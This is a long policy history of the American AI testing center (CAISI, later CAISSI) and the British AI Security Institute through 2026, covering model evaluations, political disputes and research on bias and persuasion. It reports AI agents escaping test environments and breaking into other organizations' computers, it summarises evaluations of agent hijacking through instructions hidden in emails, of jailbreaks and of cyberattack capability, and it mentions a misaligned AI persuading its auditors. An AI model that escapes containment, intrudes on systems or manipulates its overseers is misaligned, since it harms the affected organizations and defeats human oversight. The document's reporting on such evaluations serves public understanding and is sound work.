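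Lutnick summed up the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk noted that the center called the results preliminary, warned of "methodological limitations" in its measurements and denied asserting any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general". That denial is hard to reconcile with a comparison of models' performance, but it does show that the center's staff wanted some distance from Lutnick's slogan.

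### Was the evaluation fair?

The fullest criticism came from Hartford, a developer who builds models without the usual refusals. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation "industrial policy" presented as security research. Hartford first objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft in the weights. Hartford accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and downloading the model and running it locally, which does not.

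Hartford is right that the results are not evidence of spying, but an agent can be dangerous without a backdoor. If it obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email, any criminal can use such an email to get a company's passwords, wherever the agent runs.

Hartford also objected that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, and that weak safeguards might be common to open models rather than specific to Chinese ones. This is a better objection, because CAISI included only one open American model, gpt-oss, which makes it hard to separate the effect of openness from the effect of nationality. The headline comparisons on hijacking and jailbreaking make this harder still by grouping the American models together.

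Outsiders couldn't reproduce the tests that CAISI kept private. But privacy helps prevent developers from training models on the test questions, by accident or on purpose, which can raise scores without making the models more capable. Letting independent researchers inspect the tests confidentially would address much of the objection to keeping them private.

The political test is the hardest part to defend as a comparison between countries. Its questions were about China, and it measured how closely answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so American models were always likely to do well. CAISI ran no matching test of whether American models repeat their own government's claims, so the result can't show that they are politically neutral. It is still useful to someone deciding whether to use DeepSeek for research on Chinese history, because censorship can make a model less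 accurate. The test was also an odd choice for CAISI, whose political superiors had objected to official judgments about what AI may say.

The evaluation also had smaller problems. Its cost comparison paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their performance, and the choice of pair affects the result. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newly released V3.2. But any careful evaluation risks being out of date when it appears, and waiting for the next model would only have postponed the problem.

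People with different aims used the findings. Lutnick cited DeepSeek's lag as a reason to buy American. A week later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington research organization, acknowledged the lag but treated DeepSeek's improvement as a warning. It urged the government to broaden its export controls and enforce them better.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

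CAISI's next reports make it harder to dismiss the work as promotion. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. But Kimi outscored GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1 percent to 91.8 percent. On the political test, which now had more questions, Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English.

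By May 2026 the center had a better way of expressing the gap between countries. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the pattern of successes and failures, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that defeat others.

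CAISI scored the models' abilities on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the Chinese lag at about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched American models only two months old. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which guards against picking the ones that make a rival look bad.

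This time the cost comparison favored V4, which CAISI found cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. The savings reached 53 percent on one benchmark, but V4 cost 41 percent more on another. A body that existed only to praise American products would have had little reason to include this among its key findings.

The hijacking result also changed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly available attacks had hijacked GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but less well than closed American ones. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did and, in ten tasks, never refused to help build working cyberattacks. The assessment included no test of party narratives. CAISI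 released it on July 17, after the administration had halted the center's publications in June.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 at four to seven months. Because Britain has less at stake in American dominance, its figures suggest that CAISI did not exaggerate the lag, at least on cyber.

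The two institutes also kept working together, whatever Lutnick's mandate implied about foreign governments. Later in July, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so a model whose weights Moonshot planned to release could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. This finding matters for public safety regardless of which country leads in AI.

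The center also worked on subjects other than China. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists an initiative on standards for AI agents, a project with the non-profit OpenMined on testing AI without exposing confidential data, and a partnership on evaluation with the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing. NIST also lists guidance on the statistics of evaluations and a draft on uplift studies, with public comments due by February 22, 2027.

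### The testing agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI could test the companies' models before and after release, and in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping, so testing it without refusals gives a better measure of what it can do. Experts from other agencies could take part or comment through the taskforce the institute had set up in 2024.

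A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms that reflected the new mandate and the Action Plan (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Five leading American developers therefore had agreements with a body that, according to Axios, many had expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI.

NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The figure shows that much more testing was happening than the public could see. It doesn't show how thorough the tests were, how many the institute had carried out before June 2025, or whether any company changed a model as a result.

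The announcement soon disappeared. On May 11, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link led to an error message. The link later redirected visitors to the center's website. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cited a source who said officials had told CAISI staff, without giving a reason, to take the page down. The Commerce Department and the White House would not explain the removal on the record or confirm that the program was continuing. By then, NIST had already emailed the opening paragraphs to its subscribers.

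The most likely background to the removal is a dispute over who should test advanced models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a split between Commerce officials and national security aides, which one person called a "knife fight". This doesn't prove that the dispute caused the removal, but the episode shows that the center's new name and mandate had not given it secure control even over its own announcements.

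### A rescue or a change of purpose?

One view is that the renaming saved the institute. In February 2025 its staff were expecting mass dismissals, and the administration had just said publicly that it did not want to talk about AI safety. Sixteen months later, CAISI was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden, according to two sources cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Paul Christiano, whose hiring had caused the dispute inside NIST in 2024, was its head of AI safety. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year loan, compared with $10 million in 2024.

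The new purpose also won the center Republican support. In January 2026, the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) described it as a "hub for AI technical expertise". In a letter released in June, Republican Senator Ted Budd defended the center to the White House (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its findings on DeepSeek's security flaws, which could help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Such work seems much more likely to win his support than a study of bias in career advice.

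But the center's survival doesn't prove that the renaming saved it. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists before he took office, Republicans such as Jay Obernolte had supported a testing body in 2024, and the largest AI companies wanted one too. By spring 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had given officials a new reason to want tests. The center's changed purpose probably made it easier to defend, but nobody can say whether Lutnick would otherwise have closed it.

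The opposing view is that the administration turned a public safety body into an instrument of competition. A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The mandate supports this reading. It requires the center to test American companies' products, serve as their contact point and oppose foreign rules on them, which creates a conflict of interest even if each task is reasonable by itself. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving the center to another department, partly because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with the center's safety work.

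The evaluations fit this view less well, since the published numbers don't show that political pressure distorted the measurements. CAISI reported that one Chinese model was cheaper than a comparable American one on most benchmarks, and that another had withstood all the publicly available hijacking attacks. Its estimates of the cyber gap were also close to Britain's.

The choice of what to publish changed more. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released reports on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The main model evaluations published under the new name, CAISI, assessed Chinese models against American ones. These could help a hospital choose between DeepSeek and GPT-5, but would be much less useful for choosing between two American models. They also didn't test whether a model might deceive its operators or resist their control, which an official interested in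 "demonstrable risks" might have wanted to know. The institute's earlier reports had the same gap, so the renaming doesn't fully explain it.

The administration had reportedly just ordered the center to stop publishing its research, so in the letter Budd asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible". He valued publication for the reasons given in the Action Plan, as a way to help American companies and expose the weaknesses of Chinese models.

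## Did a national security mandate protect the American center in 2026?

In 2026 the American center kept testing AI models, but it lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, and had little say in the government's main decisions about AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given the center a national security mandate in June 2025, which helped it in some months and hurt it in others.

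Treating a risk as a matter of national security can protect a small agency, because few politicians want to cut work on weapons or cyberattacks. It can also lead other agencies to take over that work. A standards body that measures a risk to consumers normally publishes the result, but officials who see the same risk as a threat to the nation normally keep the result secret, since an enemy might use it. Agencies that already handle secrets can then claim the task, because they have cleared staff, secure buildings, bigger budgets, and heads who regularly attend the meetings where presidents make decisions. If this happened to the center, secrecy should have grown as officials became more worried about AI, and security agencies should have received new tasks even where the center had more expertise.

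In March 2026 the center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas to NIST's advisory committee, according to NIST (2026). They included spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None explicitly mentioned testing American models for dangerous abilities.

### Mythos and a director who lasted four days

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Lutnick had told the center to focus on "demonstrable" risks, and Mythos clearly posed one.

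The White House changed course quickly. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety efforts, but that the West Wing and the National Security Council were now pushing for an agreement on advanced models within weeks.

By then the center had lost one director. In April the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and he was out after four days. According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign and that the White House had only just realized he used to work for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a different version to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still in onboarding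 when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns and gave no reason for the change.

The two accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns ever held the job. The Post's version explains more. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions, so a director from Anthropic was politically awkward. Transformer also attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company. The department's version could still be true, since Burns could have been both in onboarding and unwelcome at the White House.

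Security politics hurt the center here, though not because a stronger agency wanted its work. Hegseth had targeted a company with a national security designation, and the center probably lost a specialist in frontier models as a result, just when officials needed one. The policy was also inconsistent, since, as Mitchell noted, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Mythos at the time.

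The mandate seemed to be protecting the center again on May 5, when the center announced testing agreements with three more companies. Axios reported that Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications. The announcement disappeared within days. In CNN's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold later cited sources who said the White House had requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign.

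### Executive Order 14409

Trump's advisers spent May disagreeing about that order. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", and other officials quickly played this down, Axios reported. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, drew the opposite conclusion from the same security concerns. He argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months whatever American companies did, so the urgent job was to strengthen American computer systems. If he was right, the threat to national security was serious, but there was little reason to have a testing center.

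Those who did want testing disagreed mainly about where to put it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, proposed a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials replied that this would make companies less willing to cooperate and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web. The concern about other countries seems right. The concern about companies is less certain because the NSA was apparently already using Mythos, though a company may be glad to sell to a spy agency and still not want the agency to test its models.

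The Next Web, citing a text obtained by Axios, reported that a draft order would have given the center a formal mandate. Trump canceled the signing on May 21, saying he worried that the order could weaken America's advantage in AI. Allies of the technology industry had lobbied against the order because they considered it too close to Biden's approach.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the version he signed on June 2, gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. Within 60 days they had to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it. Developers may then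 give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

The order never mentions the center. It lists the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among several officials whom the three agencies must consult.

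Lutnick had given the center a mandate to lead "unclassified" evaluations of national security risks, which left it exposed when the president made the main process classified. The center could then contribute to that process but had no claim to lead it, and this required no change to its written mandate.

The choice of agencies only partly fits the expected pattern. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about breaking into computers, so giving it a leading role made sense. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury isn't a security agency in the usual sense, and it understands threats to banks but not AI in general. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken an interest in what Mythos might do to the financial system, and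 the Wall Street Journal described the order as a win for him. An agency's political influence seems to have mattered at least as much as its experience with secrets.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear who should do technical work such as building the tests. It also saw the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, and gave protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security. That example doesn't fit the order's main test very well, because the test measures what a model could do to other people's computers.

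The order's testing process covers only cyber capabilities. The center's mandate also included chemistry and biology, and the order gave no other agency the lead on those subjects.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models like Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman called Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort".

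There is a good case for keeping some findings secret. A full report on a model like Mythos might reveal which prompts get past its safeguards, or describe unfixed software flaws. A tester could omit those details and still publish the main results, as the British institute did with its work on biology, but deciding what is safe to publish takes time, and officials in June were in a hurry.

Gold reported in late August that the White House had also told the center to step back from interagency meetings. Protecting the center's sensitive findings didn't require this, because officials at such meetings can keep a secret. A dispute over who should do the testing explains the exclusion much better. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to work the center was already doing.

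The halt was also only partial. In July the center still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, the one of Kimi K3. The first reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks, which might have been useful to a criminal choosing a model. Officials may have reasoned that anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so defenders needed the warning more than attackers did. They may also have seen an advantage in publicizing the flaws of Chinese products.

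It's hard to say how much the public lost. The center had not published an evaluation devoted to an American model since 2024, so the June instruction mainly ended the prospect of new reports rather than a regular supply of them. But the timing was bad, because people now had a much stronger reason to want these reports.

Senator Ted Budd objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He only copied Lutnick, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House. Budd didn't dispute that AI had become a security matter. He praised the NSA's expertise, warned about adversaries stealing technology or corrupting the data models learn from, and asked the administration to let the NSA and the center work together. He also argued that open findings help researchers outside government, who build on each other's tests.

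Budd's support is some of the best evidence that the security mandate protected the center. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks after his letter, although nothing shows that the letter led to its release.

### Export controls and a second resignation

Three days after the Journal's story, the center's parent department showed that it could restrict access to a model. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau had apparently acted on another company's warning about a way to bypass the models' restrictions.

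The center had a small part in this. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Bessent, Lutnick, Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, mattered far more. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that the episode had restored Lutnick's standing in the administration. Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at a summit of world leaders while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

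The security framing strengthened the Commerce Department but did little for the center inside it. The department can use export control law to stop a company from supplying a model to foreigners. The center's agreements let it examine a model, but don't oblige anyone to act on what it finds.

Its technical contribution was also hard to see from outside. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have passed on its findings privately. If so, secrecy kept it from showing that its work was any good, which matters a lot for a small agency with no legal powers.

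Fall resigned after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that the resignation was confirmed on July 20. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while remaining NIST's director. Whatever Fall's reasons were, the center now had no full-time leader just as officials were finishing the rules for testing models. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick asking about the lack of a permanent director.

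Paul Christiano apparently left the center too, since by late August Gold was describing him as its former senior technical adviser. He told CNN there was a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. Lutnick's mandate for the center doesn't mention that risk.

### The framework companies could not copy

On August 4, officials showed several major technology companies the framework that the June order had called for. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would know the details. Officials had earlier sent companies a draft and received their proposed changes, but at the August meeting they didn't let anyone scan or photograph the final text. People in the industry were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop*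 (2026) of September 9.

Some of the framework's content leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and it excludes open models. The center's best-known public work since 2025 had been on open Chinese models, so the public could read about security problems only in models the framework didn't cover.

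Londoño (2026) criticized the secrecy of government AI testing in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization usually skeptical of regulation. Government evaluation is supposed to give people a second opinion on a company's claims about its product. If outsiders don't know the criteria, the evaluators or the results, they have to take the word of the White House and the companies. They may also suspect that a developer's political connections determined whether it got approval. Londoño accepted that some details should stay classified because attackers could use them, but saw no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

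The White House had shown the framework to developers, so the secrecy is hard to defend as a way to stop them from learning the exact threshold and building models to stay just below it.

Keeping the framework secret may also have made it less useful for security. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer their models, because they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to. The White House did not tell Semafor why it was keeping the framework secret.

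In July OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and broken into another organization's computers, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. But the framework that companies saw in August included no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. A company could tell officials privately, but engineers at other companies would then have to discover the same weakness themselves.

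Secrecy had now spread from the center's test results to the rules for testing and, potentially, to accidents. That is close to what the national security explanation predicts. It is less clear that the center itself lost influence in August. Transformer had reported that the center would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and Gold found that much of the industry still saw it as the natural place to go. Some officials favored the NSA, but opponents argued that only the center had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

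### "Super Intelligence"

The center's next change of name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" and had nothing to do with safety or security. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the complaint to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the AI Action Plan that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". On September 19, 2026, Trump ran a poll on his social network, Truth Social, offering names such as "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence". Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" from then on.

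The executive order followed on September 29. It directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law allows, and not to acknowledge the older terms. The next day, NIST revised its main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

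NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same tasks that Lutnick announced for the center in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center had received a new mandate along with its new name in 2025, but in 2026 it had to change its name because the president had renamed the whole technology.

The new term creates some confusion. The center tests present-day models for hacking and chemistry skills, but its name includes "superintelligence," which researchers have long used for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. A reader who didn't know about the order could easily conclude that the government had made the most extreme AI risks its priority, even though the center's mandate still omits loss of control.

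### Closer to the White House

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He also made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. In the spring, security officials had wanted to put model testing under the intelligence director. Clayton's appointment gave his office a leading role in AI policy but did not put testing under it.

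The administration then reportedly planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed the news to a report by The Information, a technology news site. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to the officials making decisions about AI.

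The coordination problems were real. In June Axios had described a worsening clash between Cairncross and Bessent over the response to Mythos, and in May the White House had made the center delete an announcement that didn't fit its plans. But the White House had caused some of these problems itself, since the center couldn't easily coordinate with agencies whose meetings it couldn't attend.

The plan may also have been less of a change than it looked. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly with him about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. If so, Cairncross wasn't an outsider when he helped stop the center's reports in June, and Lutnick had given up part of his control before the order or the halt.

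On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might politicize the center's decisions, or that the center's findings might be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It said that Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

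Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That hope is reasonable, since the center's tests had little influence in June partly because the decision-makers were elsewhere. Transformer cited Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, as an example of that institute's close links to government. Her two roles have not stopped the institute from publishing critical findings.

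But the British institute also has its own directors, who sign its warnings. The American center had only an acting head, and its officials were to report to two men, one of whom had helped to silence the center. An informal arrangement is a particular problem because it leaves no clear record of who asked for a change to a report. The center's allocation was still $10 million a year when the Associated Press wrote about it.

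### Work that continued

The center kept producing technical work under its third name. On October 28, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center. Most earlier tests in this area used openly harmful requests, but DualChem has 600 questions whose purpose is ambiguous, since the same procedure might produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts wrote or selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

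FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports the results for about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a dangerous use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the results showed no such pattern. This is more worrying for a safety tester than the accuracy scores, because it suggests that the models can spot a risk without taking it into account.

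The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. The partnership began in February 2025, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute, and continued through two name changes. A company announced the results publicly, which may have been easier than getting the White House to approve a government report.

In October the center also issued public advice with the NSA, CISA and others on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). NIST says the advice covers incidents during training and evaluation, the stages when AI agents had broken out of companies' test environments that summer. The security agencies were therefore working with the center, not simply replacing it, on a subject close to loss of control, under a mandate that doesn't mention loss of control.

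On November 24 the center followed this with draft guidance on uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such guidance carries little risk of exposing secrets and suits a standards agency. But neither the center's page nor NIST's news list shows any evaluation of a specific model by the center after July.

The security mandate seems to have protected the center's existence and its testing, but made its independence easier to take away. The mandate alone probably wasn't enough to take it away, because the center had worked mainly on national security risks since 2024 and published its reports without much trouble until May 2026. Mythos made the work important enough for powerful officials to want control of it. They would probably have wanted control whether the government called the danger safety or security, because a model that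 can break into banks concerns the Treasury and the NSA.

Britain's institute also has a national security mandate and withholds its most sensitive findings, but it published more in 2026 than the American center did. No more powerful British agency tried to take over its testing, and ministers wanted its warnings made public. In Washington, the officials with the most reason to keep the center's findings quiet were also starting to manage it.

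## What happened to bias and social harms?

British ministers said another part of the department was dealing with discrimination by AI, and the British institute continued to study several other social harms. American officials kept the word "bias" but used it mostly to mean political slant. Neither government claimed that discrimination by AI had stopped mattering.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

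In a statement to Parliament on February 24, 2025, Kyle (2025) cited work on AI assurance (ways of checking that an AI system is fit to use) and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge as examples of how his department handled these issues elsewhere. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) gives the competition's opening date as October 16, 2023, about two weeks before the AI Safety Institute opened, so the competition can't have taken over anything from the institute.

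The program was also small. The Open University, one of the winners, reports that four of 75 applications received money. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the total at just over £465,000, or about 0.7 percent of the institute's budget for 2025–26. Kyle described the program in the present tense, but it ended in March 2025, within five weeks of his statement. DSIT announced no second round in its final report, published that December.

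The projects did produce useful results. The company Coefficient Systems tested nine language models as recruiters. For each of four jobs, it wrote eight nearly identical CVs under different names and had each model rank them 200 times. The direction of the bias depended on the job. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources post and men for a senior software engineering one, so a test on a single job would have been misleading.

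Researchers at King's College London used more than 10,000 patient records to examine a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. The model performed worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The hospital data it was based on also underrepresented women who had suffered cardiac arrests. The researchers redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians then agreed with it in about 90 percent of test cases.

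The other two projects' findings were more mixed. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that alerts tutors to struggling students. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant difference in how a financial model interpreted news about richer and poorer countries, although the model was inconsistent in other ways. DSIT nevertheless concluded that every project had found some bias, which seems to overstate the findings.

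Two regulators supported the challenge and have duties that will outlast it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act, which prohibits discrimination by sex, race and other characteristics. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Both told DSIT that their work on AI was continuing, and the ICO mentioned automated decisions in particular. Neither gave a budget or staff number for this work. Their powers come from legislation, so those powers did not depend on Kyle's department, which the government abolished in July 2026.

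### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept the parts of its social research on how AI influences people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included a survey on emotional reliance, in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

AISI carried out a much larger study, on persuasion, with the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Five of the eight authors are affiliated with AISI.

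In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

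| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

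AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

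In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised an extra 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. After five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change many votes months later, though regular conversations might. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a political campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of a stranger's attention.

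The institute probably kept persuasion as a subject after the renaming because it fits the others. Criminals could use a persuasive model for scams, and hostile states could use one for propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system could talk its human auditors into a wrong decision. Biased career advice has no such link to an adversary or to loss of control.

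Despite Kyle's assurances about freedom of speech, this study required researchers to count false claims in political arguments. That is closer to the American dispute over speech than comparing CVs is. If an American agency had published the study, Senator Cruz would probably have sent it a letter objecting.

### How "bias" changed meaning in Washington

NIST studied bias long before the AI Safety Institute existed. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reports that the agency had studied bias in facial recognition for decades. In that work, bias typically means that a system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

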